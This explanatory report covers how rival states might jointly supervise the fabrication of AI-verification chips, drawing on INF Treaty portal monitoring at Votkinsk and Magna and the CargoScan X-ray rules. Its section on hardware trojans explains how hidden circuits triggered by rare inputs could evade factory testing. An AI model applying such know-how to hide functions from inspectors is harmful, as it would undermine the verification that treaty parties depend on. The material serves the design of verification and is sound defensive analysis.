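# Resident inspectors at production plants as a precedent for jointly supervised chip fabrication

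## Why rival states might supervise chip production together, and how a fab works

Joint supervision of chip fabrication is a proposed way to verify international agreements on artificial intelligence. Rival states, or an international body acting for them, would station inspectors at the plant that makes certain chips, so that neither side has to take the maker's word for what the chips contain. The idea borrows from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived outside an American one at Magna, Utah. It also borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors work inside plants that make nuclear fuel.

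Chips matter to AI agreements because they are the part of AI development that a foreign government has some hope of finding and counting. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, running for months. A treaty might cap the size of training runs or require certain tests before a company releases a model. Under either rule, inspectors would need to know how those chips had been used.

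A verification chip produces readings or signatures that serve as that evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one scheme in which sensors log the power that AI chips draw. The data centre's owner declares the jobs it ran. The inspecting party (the state or international body that sends the inspectors) then estimates how much power those jobs should have needed and checks whether the log shows more. To make the log hard to forge, the sensor's chip could sign each reading with a secret key stored in its circuits. Other schemes put the monitoring inside the AI chip or tap the cables between servers. A "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, is a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and can record that chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About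 AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

None of this helps a state that suspects the chip's maker. If an American plant makes the sensors and China installs them in its data centres, China has reason to fear a hidden function that copies its models or shuts down its servers on command. If a Chinese plant makes them, the United States has reason to fear that they under-report. Baker and colleagues take both worries seriously and warn that, without strong precautions, such devices could carry hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

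*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers what rival states might do if they do not trust the monitoring of chips. They could open all their workloads to view or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm that the hardware has no power. Switching off the chips would be expensive because it would forfeit the income from running existing models.

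Some cheaper alternatives to sharing a factory solve part of the problem. A state can buy the equipment it owns and operates from suppliers it trusts. It can also run the same computation on devices from different makers and compare the results, which exposes a device that misreports but may miss one that reports correctly while leaking data. For the computers that analyse the evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting party supply and run the machines, while the inspected state controls what information leaves the site. The hard case is a device that must be installed in a rival's data centre, connected to its machines, and trusted by both governments. For that device they propose a single design, as simple as possible, open to all parties and perhaps jointly developed. The inspected state would oversee manufacture and assembly, scan the finished devices, and take a random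 sample apart.

### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip that makes it leak data, fail or misreport. Someone could introduce one during design, while the design is being sent to the factory, or during fabrication.

Agreement on the design deals with only part of this. A suspicious user can compare installed software with the approved copy bit by bit, but there is no equivalent check for silicon. A valid signature shows that the chip holds the right key, but not that the circuits around the key are the approved ones. The chip cannot reliably check itself either, since any self-check runs on the circuits in question. Baker and colleagues make the same point about firmware, the low-level software stored on a chip, because a malicious version might falsify its report about itself.

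They split the checking of a chip into three claims: the design is free of backdoors, the layout (the geometric drawing that goes to the factory) corresponds to that design, and the manufactured chip matches the layout. Two teams of engineers can argue over the design and the layout in an office, with files and computers, before production begins, though this can take a lot of computing. One way to check a layout is to regenerate it from the design, and Baker and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design. A small verification chip should need far fewer. Examining the files cannot establish whether the silicon matches the layout, because that depends on what happens in the factory.

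Ordinary testing does not establish it either. Factory tests are designed to catch chips that don't work properly, but a trojan can leave all the normal functions intact until a trigger activates it. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> candidates, and a tester that tried a billion every second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Laboratories can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph it under an electron microscope. This is much more informative, but it destroys the chip, so the parties have to infer the condition of the remaining chips from the one they took apart.

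Commercial chip security usually depends on trusting somebody. For example, a company may distrust the factory but trust its own designers. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty rules out such trust, because a government could get the designer, manufacturer, data-centre operator and user to work together against the inspecting party. But a treaty also makes on-site inspection an option, which is unusual in commercial security.

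### From layout to die

A fab is a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. It receives each chip's layout, a layer-by-layer drawing of every shape it has to print. To create the layout, designers first describe the chip's behaviour in a specialised programming language. Software then turns this description into a list of logic gates and connections, and turns that list into the layout. Once both parties to an agreement have approved the layout, it becomes the reference design against which they can compare finished chips.

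A mask shop, which may belong to the fab or to another company, transfers each layer of the drawing to a mask (also called a reticle). The fab uses this patterned plate, roughly 15 centimetres square, to print that layer on the wafer. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks. They deserve inspectors' attention because an altered shape on a mask reappears on every wafer printed with it.

A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern plants and less than a millimetre thick. It carries many copies of the same chip, each called a die. Wafers travel in lots, usually of 25, inside closed carriers that an overhead rail moves from machine to machine. In a modern plant hardly anyone touches a wafer, and a visitor looking through the window sees mostly carriers and the outsides of machines.

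The machines in a fab repeat a short cycle. One coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. Another uses light and a mask to print a pattern on the film, then moves the wafer slightly and prints again until the pattern covers the wafer. A developer washes away part of the film, and a machine treats the bare areas by etching material away, implanting atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or depositing a new layer. Machines then strip off the remaining film and clean, polish and measure the wafer, and the lot goes back for the next mask.

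The early cycles build the transistors, the switches that do the computing. The later ones build the wiring, which consists of metal lines in stacked layers of insulator, joined by vertical connections. An advanced process takes many hundreds of steps and several months. The lot shares its machines with other customers' lots throughout, so an inspector who follows one product will pass a good deal that does not concern the inspecting party.

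When the wiring is complete, fine needles touch the contacts on each die while a tester runs electrical checks and marks the failures. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies. Packaging, which mounts the die in a protective case and gives it external electrical connections, often happens at another site and sometimes in another country. A final test follows. An inspector who never left the fab could therefore miss a die swapped after it leaves, as well as a bad mask made elsewhere.

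If a verification chip is 5 millimetres square, about 2,700 fit on a wafer and some 67,000 in a lot. Baker and colleagues think that tight monitoring could require one sensor for every AI chip in a data centre, and cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 processors in 2024. Two million sensor chips would take about thirty lots, or somewhat more to allow for rejects. Inspectors might therefore have to follow particular lots for some months, which is much less work than permanently supervising everything a fab makes.

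### Proposals to inspect fabs

Several research groups have proposed inspectors or monitoring equipment in fabs, mostly in order to count chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI, has published two of the more detailed treatments of the subject. Scher and Thiergart's report, dated November 2024 and reissued in June 2025, is a catalogue of verification methods. It includes monitoring fabs as a way to register AI chips when they are made, before cameras or on-chip mechanisms take over the monitoring. If chips are to attest to their own location, somebody must also check that they left the factory with the right mechanism and enough protection against tampering. For this the report lists inspectors, cameras and staff interviews at fabs, and comparing randomly chosen chips with their design. Scher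 and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods in the catalogue need years of research before anyone could use them.

MIRI's second paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty with a separate article on chip production. A technical body under a US–Chinese council would coordinate the monitoring of new AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until they reach a declared data centre. Plants that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could cap annual output. The legal drafting is quite detailed, but the article does not specify what inspectors would do inside a fab, leaving the monitoring methods to an annex that does not yet exist. The article is meant to stop chips from going missing. Another article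 relies on tamper-proof cameras and on-chip mechanisms to monitor how the chips are used, but the production article has no procedure for certifying that such equipment is trustworthy.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, so the host (the state where the plant stands, together with the plant's operator) may be neither of the two rivals. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. A simple verification chip would not need TSMC's most advanced process, so the parties would have more plants to choose from.

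*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an earlier study by Baker, lists measures for advanced fabs based on nuclear practice: declared inventories of AI chips and chip-making machines, checks of the plant's design, continuous monitoring of the perimeter and exits, instruments on the production line, and inspections for tampering and diversion. He calls the list hypothetical and "not a policy suggestion". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspections or continuous monitoring of fabs to establish how many chips a plant makes and of what kind. If states had agreed to build only chips with certain built-in controls, the same inspections could reveal a plant that left them out, though subtle alterations to the controls are harder to detect.

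The emphasis on numbers appears in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. Three proposals include fab inspections, which the paper classifies as a way to keep new chips from escaping control. None of the categories in its tables covers whether a chip matches its design. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking could work today, since only a handful of companies make advanced logic chips, high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced printing machines. However, they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which a plant owner would raise first.

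Work on attached devices focuses mostly on whether the chip itself can be trusted. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) requires that a FlexHEG contain no backdoors for secret surveillance or control and no deliberate flaws that insiders could exploit, and that third parties be able to verify its operation. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), has a section of about two pages on overseeing production, separate from its sections on how rivals could agree on a trusted design. Baker and colleagues say more about methods, but mostly about examining finished chips. They cover the oversight of manufacturing in a few words in a table, which lists it as an alternative or supplement to taking chips apart and marks it as technically ambitious. Their study is a RAND working paper that had not been formally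 peer reviewed.

### The state of diplomacy

All of these proposals come from researchers, while governments have been discussing something much more modest. In late September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after President Trump's preferred name for the technology. The official texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical apart from that name. They provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Before the November talks, as Mint reported in *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in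 control and setting up the incident channel. These aims do not include verifying chips.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so for now chips are mainly a trade dispute between the two governments. Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* that, on the same visit, Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that his government would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A treaty with resident inspectors would be a large departure from that position. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen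 even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents were due to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

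## How inspectors watched the gates of the Votkinsk and Magna plants

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to make no more. Each side could send inspectors to watch the other side's missiles being burned, blown up or sawn apart. It was harder to check that neither side was building new ones, because the Soviet Union intended to keep making a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one.

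The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, had assembled the banned SS-20, a mobile, three-warhead missile that could reach Western Europe from Soviet territory. It went on assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that was permitted. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a copy of a chapter from the official history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. An observer could not have told which missile was inside a closed railcar by watching it pass.

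Article VI of the INF Treaty allowed each side to produce one type of permitted missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile. In exchange, Article XI allowed the other side to watch the exits of the plant that assembled it. The treaty gave inspectors no other view of such a plant, since ordinary inspections covered bases, depots and repair shops but not missile production plants (U.S. State Department, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987). Lajoie, then director of the inspection agency, recalls in *The INF Treaty* that the American side in particular had insisted on watching the gates.

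The United States made no missile of this ambiguous kind, so it had no plant that qualified. To keep the arrangement reciprocal, the treaty let the Soviet Union monitor a former production plant, Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, near Salt Lake City. Hercules, a private company, had made rocket motors there for the Pershing II, an American missile that the treaty banned, from 1982 until June 1987, a year before the Soviet inspectors arrived.

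### The inspectors' rights

Portal monitoring is a continuous watch over a plant's exits and perimeter from outside. From 1 July 1988, thirty days after the treaty took effect, each side could keep up to 30 resident inspectors (inspectors who live near a plant for weeks or months) at the other's plant. They could monitor it 24 hours a day for up to 13 years and patrol the perimeter, but not go inside.

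Since the inspectors had to stay outside, the host had to arrange the plant so that anything large passed them on its way out. Section IX of the treaty's Inspection Protocol (U.S. State Department text) required an agreed perimeter and a single portal with at most one road and one rail line, no more than 50 metres apart. Every vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, or the longest stage of one, had to leave through the portal. The plant could have at most two other exits, which the inspecting party could fit with sensors. Aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency, and only after the host told the inspectors.

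The inspecting party could put up three buildings just outside the perimeter, with a combined floor area of 150 square metres, for a headquarters and a data centre, and a storehouse of up to 500 square metres. The host supplied electricity, water, heating, concrete, timber and at least two telephone lines, and the inspecting party paid for them. The host had to make sure that the inspecting party could set up a permanent monitoring system within six months, and could not interfere with the equipment once it was in place.

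Another clause made the right to monitor depend on continued production. After the second year, if neither side assembled a missile of the ambiguous kind for 12 consecutive months, both lost that right until one of them resumed assembly. Only the Soviet Union made such a missile, so its inspectors could stay in Utah only as long as Votkinsk kept assembling SS-25s.

### One vehicle at the gate

When a railcar was due to leave Votkinsk with a load large and heavy enough to be an SS-20 or its longest stage, the host had to declare the load before it reached the portal and state whether it contained a missile or stage of at least that size and weight. The longest stage counted as a whole missile, so the host could not avoid the rule by shipping a missile in pieces.

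Under the protocol, inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle that came out, declared or not. If it was too small or too light to hold the banned item, they had to let it go without further inspection. They also had to keep delays to a minimum. The Americans at Votkinsk relied on size because they had decided not to install scales. When a vehicle left the plant, sensors in the ground set off an alarm in their data centre. Lajoie describes an infrared device that traced the vehicle's outline and compared it with the dimensions of an SS-20.

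If a vehicle is large enough to hold a missile but the host says that it doesn't, the inspectors may look inside. They release it if they can see, or confirm with a tape measure, that nothing in it is large enough to be or conceal the banned item. If they find a crate or covered object that is large enough, the host has to prove that it neither is nor conceals the banned item, though the protocol does not prescribe how. Colonel George Connell, one of the first two American commanders at Votkinsk, told the *Boston Globe* that "everything is suspect" until the Soviets proved otherwise, according to the Federation of American Scientists copy of the agency's history.

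If the host declared that a vehicle held a missile, as it did for each SS-25, the inspectors measured the canister while the host's escort watched. They used their own equipment, but only on the outside, and had to leave the missile undamaged. The treaty also allowed the Americans to X-ray the canister and, eight times a year, to look inside an opened one.

The protocol required a member of each side to sign the measurements when the inspectors took them. If something remained unclear, the inspectors could ask for an explanation through the escort and have the host photograph the object. Any question still open went into a monthly report, along with the measurements, any photographs and the number of vehicles that the host had declared to contain a large missile or stage. The chief inspector had to hand over the report in English and Russian within three days of the end of the month. The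 host could add comments. Both sides signed two originals and kept one each.

The protocol required the report to be factual, and did not require a judgment on whether the host was complying with the treaty. Lajoie likewise said that his inspectors recorded what they found and sent it to Washington, where others judged compliance. This must have made it much easier for a Soviet officer to sign an American report, since he was only agreeing to a count and some lengths.

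At Magna the routine was simpler because the rocket motors were smaller and the Soviet team had little equipment at first. The inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether a missile stage or other cargo exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage. In December 1989 the two governments reduced the length threshold to 3.25 metres. Vehicles too small to carry such a stage could leave by the other two exits, which Soviet inspectors also watched.

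The size limit left smaller parts unchecked. An SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, shorter than the first, so it could have left Votkinsk in a lorry too small to require inspection. This mattered little because nobody could build an SS-20 without the first stage. But the method depends on the banned object being too large to hide, and a carrier holding 25 wafers would fit in the boot of a car.

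### Fences, housing and equipment

According to the agency's history of preparations at the two sites, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Hercules still made other rocket motors at Magna, and between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week. The plant was part of a larger complex. To separate the area that had made Pershing motors from the rest, the Americans enclosed its 185 acres (75 hectares) in a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, and built a new road to the portal.

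Colonel Anatoly Samarin and his 22-man team reached Utah on 2 July 1988 but waited until 5 July to start work, out of respect for the American national holiday. (*How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, a Moscow Times retrospective, reports that thirty inspectors moved there in June, but the official history and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), published that week, both give 22.) The men worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals and walked the fence at random times. They watched the gates by eye until October, when they moved into a data centre made of four prefabricated modules flown in from the Soviet Union.

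The Americans also started on 2 July, with 24 people under Colonel Douglas Englund. They lived at first in a city hotel 15 kilometres from the plant, and Soviet escorts took each shift out by bus. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, from the same history, describes a 2.5-acre compound 50 yards from the main exit, beside the road and railway. Four people were on duty at a time, and American policy required inspectors to always work in pairs. They also patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter.

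The United States staffed most of the Votkinsk post with contractors because officials wanted to keep the new inspection agency small. Hughes Technical Services won the $1.8 million contract and supplied up to 23 of the 30 inspectors, including engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, medical staff and cooks. The commander, his deputy and the treaty specialists came from the agency and handled discussions with Soviet officials. The government awarded the contract in June 1988, after the treaty had taken effect, so the agency's own teams filled in until the first Hughes staff arrived in mid-August.

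Each country built permanent housing for the other's inspectors, and the inspecting country paid for it. In West Jordan, a small town eight miles from the Magna plant, the Soviet inspectors got a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. They moved in on 18 April 1989, about two weeks after the Americans moved into their new quarters at Votkinsk. Soviet builders had put up three dormitories and an office building beside the Votkinsk plant, and the US Air Force flew in the furniture. Soviet crews helped unload one delivery in January, when the temperature was minus 38 degrees Fahrenheit. The $1.6 million does not include flights or monitoring equipment, so it understates the cost of the inspection post.

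Votkinsk missed the six-month target for a permanent monitoring system, which fell at the start of December 1988. The Americans were using the cameras, gates, traffic lights and infrared devices by June 1989, but the X-ray machine was not in regular use until the end of March 1990, 21 months after the first team arrived. Trenches, foundations and cables had to be put in, and Soviet officials had to approve documents and procedures before the machine could run. Until then the inspectors relied on tape measures and visual checks, and occasionally looked inside an opened canister. Production at Votkinsk continued throughout, but anyone planning a similar post at a chip plant would have to decide whether production could begin before the instruments worked.

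### Rules for inspectors and plant staff

Each side could propose up to 200 of its citizens as resident inspectors. The host had 20 days to reject any of them, and the protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, did not require it to give a reason. The host could later have an inspector struck from the list and sent home at once if it determined that he had broken the inspection rules or had ever committed a crime on its territory. The protocol gave the other side no right of appeal. But with up to 200 names for 30 places, a few rejections would not have left the post without inspectors.

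Officials called in-country escorts, some of them from the plant, could accompany the inspectors wherever they went. With an escort's permission, inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, but only for leisure. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who worked at Votkinsk from February 1991, called the experience "the adventure of all adventures" in a letter reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists. She wrote that thirty people lived on two and a half acres and worked 12-hour shifts at the monitors several times a week. They had to ask a full day ahead to leave the compound, and were refused about half the time.

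The inspectors had much the same legal protection as diplomats. The host could not arrest them, search their homes and offices or read their papers, and its courts could not try them unless their own government agreed. They paid no customs duty on personal belongings but could not do business on the side. Lajoie said that their privileges fell somewhat short of a diplomat's. American customs officers searched the Soviet inspectors' luggage on arrival. Escorts also checked that the equipment each team brought in had no purpose besides the inspection.

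The confidentiality rule gave the host little protection. Inspectors could not disclose what they learned, even after leaving the job, without permission from the inspecting party, which was their own government. The rule did not stop that government from using the information itself. The ban on entering the plant is what protected the host's secrets. A chip plant that admitted inspectors would lose that protection, and a similar confidentiality rule would do little to replace it.

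Some of the secrets at Magna belonged to Hercules, a company that was not a party to the treaty. The inspection agency stationed a small detachment there from April 1988 and worked with the company's managers to train every employee, including senior managers, in the treaty and in security precautions. Before the Soviet team arrived, the Americans gave it diagrams of the perimeter and roads, and photographs of the kinds of vehicle it would see. Lajoie visited a week before the inspectors came and praised the company's cooperation, though according to the history, things had started badly. He promised the local press that escorts would make sure the inspectors did "what they have to, but no more".

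People in Utah invited the Soviet inspectors to give talks, attend local events and visit their homes. The rules forbade visits to private homes, but the Soviet team chief chose which other invitations to accept, and American escorts drove the inspectors to these events and stayed with them. The Moscow Times reports that the Soviet defence ministry hired young women who had just finished language degrees to work with the mostly male American staff at Votkinsk, and that at least half a dozen marriages followed. The veterans it quotes remember mainly respect, though security officers on either side might have seen the marriages as a risk.

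### Reciprocity in practice

Almost every right in the treaty applied to both sides, so what one host did at its plant affected the other plant. Neither country had ever agreed to a round-the-clock foreign watch on an arms factory, so the planners had no earlier case to copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes an exchange of visits in early 1988. The head of the Votkinsk production association visited Magna in February. In April a Soviet delegation went on from Magna to New Mexico to see a full-scale model of the equipment the Americans wanted to install at Votkinsk, and two weeks later an American group toured the Votkinsk site.

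Once the posts were running, Soviet officials at Votkinsk regularly asked how their colleagues in Utah were being treated. Englund and Connell, who took turns as commander, often flew to Magna on their trips home so they could answer from first-hand knowledge. Either country could expect its own inspectors to be treated badly if it made life difficult for the other's.

Local meetings settled minor questions, while larger ones went to the two governments and then to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body in Geneva that the treaty had set up for disputes and practical improvements. In December 1989 the two sides signed a Memorandum of Agreement that, according to the Federation of American Scientists copy of the history, dealt with virtually every aspect of portal monitoring. It covered perimeter patrols, radios, measuring methods, staff rotation and inspectors' visits to their embassy.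 By then the inspectors had already worked for nearly a year and a half under the treaty and whatever they could agree on the spot.

### START and the closing of the Votkinsk post

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in July 1991, limited intercontinental missiles. The Americans at Votkinsk therefore had to keep track of the SS-25s as well as check that none was a disguised SS-20. The treaty came into force on 5 December 1994, and START monitoring began the next month at Votkinsk and at Pavlohrad in Ukraine, where a plant had assembled another intercontinental missile, the SS-24. According to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which succeeded the inspection agency, the Pavlohrad post closed by agreement on 31 May 1995.

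START did not allow X-rays. The monitors measured each canister, inspected it by eye and recorded every missile's unique identifier. Staff served for 3, 6 or 18 weeks at a time.

Russia had a matching right to monitor a plant at Promontory, Utah, where Thiokol assembled the Peacekeeper missile. That right ended on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making Peacekeepers. INF monitoring ended at both Votkinsk and Magna on 31 May 2001, when the 13-year inspection period ended. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START because Russia was still building missiles there, while the Russians had no monitoring post left in the United States. Their rights had run out, although AFP (2009) makes their departure sound like a choice by writing that Russia recalled its inspectors in 2001.

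For more than eight years, only the Americans had inspectors at the other side's plant, and Moscow came to resent it. The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* reported that Russia wanted no foreign monitors on its territory under the next treaty, and noted the lack of Russian monitors in America. (The Americans had been at Votkinsk since 1988, not 1991 as the article states.) Experts told AFP that Moscow regarded the arrangement as a concession by a weak Soviet Union.

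Washington did not fight very hard to keep the monitoring either. In late 2008 the Bush administration proposed a new treaty that would limit warheads but not missiles, and it left out monitoring at Votkinsk. Paula DeSutter, the official in charge of verification, told The Washington Times (2009) that there was no need to count every missile under such a treaty. She added that the Obama administration, which did want to limit missiles, could have restored the monitoring. Obama's officials replied that they "got stuck" with the earlier decision. In *Revisiting Votkinsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis found DeSutter's suggestion astonishing, since in his view her administration had already made the concession to Moscow.

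The two governments signed the closing arrangements in Geneva on 20 October 2009. Scoop's *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009) reproduces the text from an American diplomatic cable. It required the Americans to hand back, in usable condition, the buildings the Soviets had built for them, which were by then called Washington, Jefferson, Lincoln and Roosevelt. The inspectors left on 4 December 2009, as RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) reported that day. Americans had by then watched the gate for 21 years and five months. START expired on 5 December.

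New START, the treaty that followed, had no permanent monitoring at missile plants. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, each side instead had to report within 48 hours when a missile or other limited item left a production plant. Neither side had inspectors at the other's gates to check these reports against what left. Critics in Congress told The Washington Times that nothing could replace a daily presence, because satellites are poor at counting mobile missiles. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought that regular inspections, data exchanges and intelligence could fill much of the gap, depending on what the negotiators agreed.

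### Evidence of cheating and spying

The agency's history covers the first three years and mentions no banned missile at either gate. It is an official American account, but the agency had no obvious reason to hide a Soviet violation, and the history describes at length a dispute in March 1990, when missiles left Votkinsk without an X-ray and the US Secretary of State protested. The total ban made the inspectors' work easier. After the Soviet Union destroyed its last declared SS-20 in May 1991, a single one at the gate would have proved a breach without anyone having to reconcile totals.

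This is good evidence about one plant, but Lajoie warned against reading more into it. His inspectors could visit only the sites listed in the treaty, and he considered satellites and other national intelligence far more important. He also thought the Soviets were unlikely to cheat at the one place in their country where thirty Americans were permanently stationed outside. Votkinsk only assembled missiles from motors and canisters made at other factories, so a government that wanted to cheat could have sent those parts to be assembled in a different building. The inspectors at Votkinsk could not rule this out, but their presence meant that cheating would require another site, which would cost more and be easier for satellites to notice.

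The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty in February 2019, saying that Russia had tested and fielded a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied this. The monitoring at Votkinsk's gate did not cover the alleged violation, because portal monitoring had applied only to plants that made ballistic missiles and the INF inspections had ended in 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) instead lists as evidence the missile's test history, the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved.

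The American Conservative notes in an article on INF verification that fear of spying had kept inspectors out of the Soviet Union for decades. The agency's history reports no case of espionage at either plant, although an official history would be unlikely to mention one. The inspectors also learned valuable information legally. Their monthly reports gave Washington a running count of large missiles leaving Votkinsk, including SS-25s, years before any treaty limited them. When the post closed, a Republican congressional aide told The Washington Times that the United States had been "radically bad" at estimating Russian forces before such treaties. A host that agrees to resident inspectors should expect the other side's intelligence services to read the inspectors' reports, even if every inspector follows the rules.

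## How the Votkinsk inspectors were allowed to X-ray a sealed missile

The inspectors at Votkinsk could not tell from the outside measurements of a canister whether it held a banned SS-20 or a permitted SS-25, because the differences were inside. The SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25 had three, the second 3.07 metres long. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the inspection agency's history, Soviet negotiators themselves proposed letting the Americans use imaging equipment to tell the two missiles apart.

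The equipment only had to detect a 20-centimetre difference in length, but a machine that can X-ray a missile through a railcar and a canister may record much more than that. An X-ray of a solid-fuel motor can show the thickness of the casing and the shape of the hollow channel through the fuel, which governs how the thrust changes as the motor burns. Lifflander (2015), a former American inspector at Votkinsk, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that Soviet officials worried about what design details the X-rays might reveal and what the radiation might do to the fuel.

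### How CargoScan worked

The American machine, CargoScan, came from the engineering company Bechtel and stood beside a rail spur outside the plant. Its X-rays had energies of up to 9 million electronvolts, dozens of times those of a medical X-ray, and formed a vertical fan about a centimetre wide where it met the railcar. A cable pulled the railcar through the fan at 15 or 18 centimetres a second, depending on the power supply. Detectors recorded how much radiation came through, building up the picture line by line. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres, so the difference between the two second stages came to about 28 pixels.

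The rules for using the machine are in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* (Federation of American Scientists copy), which the two governments signed on 21 December 1989. Under an annex, the image could cover the 307-centimetre cylinder of the SS-25's second stage, plus 25 centimetres at the end where the scan began and 7 at the other. Within that length, it could show only two strips, along the top and bottom of the missile. The band between them, 139 centimetres high and centred on the missile's axis, had to be left out.

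The strips had to show the four points where the curved ends of the motor casing crossed the strips' inner edges. The inspectors could work out the length of the stage from these points. The first and third stages lay almost entirely outside the permitted zone. So did the middle of the second stage, where the fuel channel would have shown up most clearly. At the speeds in the annex, the beam would have been on for about 20 seconds.

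### Who controlled the scan

The two sides divided the work so that neither could take an X-ray image alone. The host opened the railcar, the inspectors looked inside and measured the canister, and the host closed the railcar and moved it to the machine. The inspectors then attached the railcar to the cable and controlled its movement.

The host put two markers on the outside of the railcar, and the inspectors switched the beam on when the first came into view and off when the second did. The host also supplied the figures for setting the height of the detectors. This gave the host a lot of influence over the image, but it could not use the markers to hide the length of the stage. A misplaced marker would have cut one end of the stage out of the image, and the inspectors could then pull the railcar back and repeat the scan.

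The host placed small radiation detectors on the side of the railcar, some inside the permitted zone and some outside it, to check that the beam stayed within the zone. Between scans, the detectors stayed in a tamper-resistant container under joint control. Before each scan, an inspector and an escort confirmed that every detector read zero, then picked two at random and exposed them to a known dose to test their accuracy. After the scan, both sides read the detectors. If the beam had strayed, the inspectors had to erase the image while the host watched, scan again and explain the incident in the monthly report.

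The host could shield the parts of the missile that were off limits, using its own shield. The inspectors had to tell the host before they switched the machine on, even for a test. The host could also use its own instruments to measure how strong the X-rays were and when the beam was on.

CargoScan displayed each image on a screen, and the inspectors stored it permanently at the portal. They also made two paper copies, which an inspector and an escort signed and which went into the monthly report. Each government therefore received the same image. Because the Americans kept their copy permanently, the Soviet Union relied for protection on the details the machine left out of the image.

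The memorandum also covered breakdowns of the X-ray machine. If the inspectors could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan, unless the host or an event beyond anyone's control had caused the fault, in which case the railcar had to wait. The Americans therefore had a reason to keep spare parts on site, which the memorandum allowed, and the host had no reason to sabotage the machine.

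The Soviet inspectors at Magna had no X-ray machine. The host had to show them any rocket stage that reached the plant's size threshold and let them measure it. Either side could end this arrangement, after which the Soviet Union could install its own scanner with a resolution no finer than 10 millimetres. Such a limit protects secrets by blurring the whole picture, which is a different method from CargoScan's strips.

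### Rules for inspection equipment

Any instrument an inspector brings, including CargoScan, might also be a spying device. Under the treaty's Inspection Protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, escorts checked equipment every time it entered the country, with the inspectors present. If an item failed, the host impounded it until the team left.

The host might tamper with equipment that stayed in the country between visits, so the inspecting party kept it in containers with its own locks and seals, inside a storeroom that neither side could open without the other. The protocol calls this a "dual key" system.

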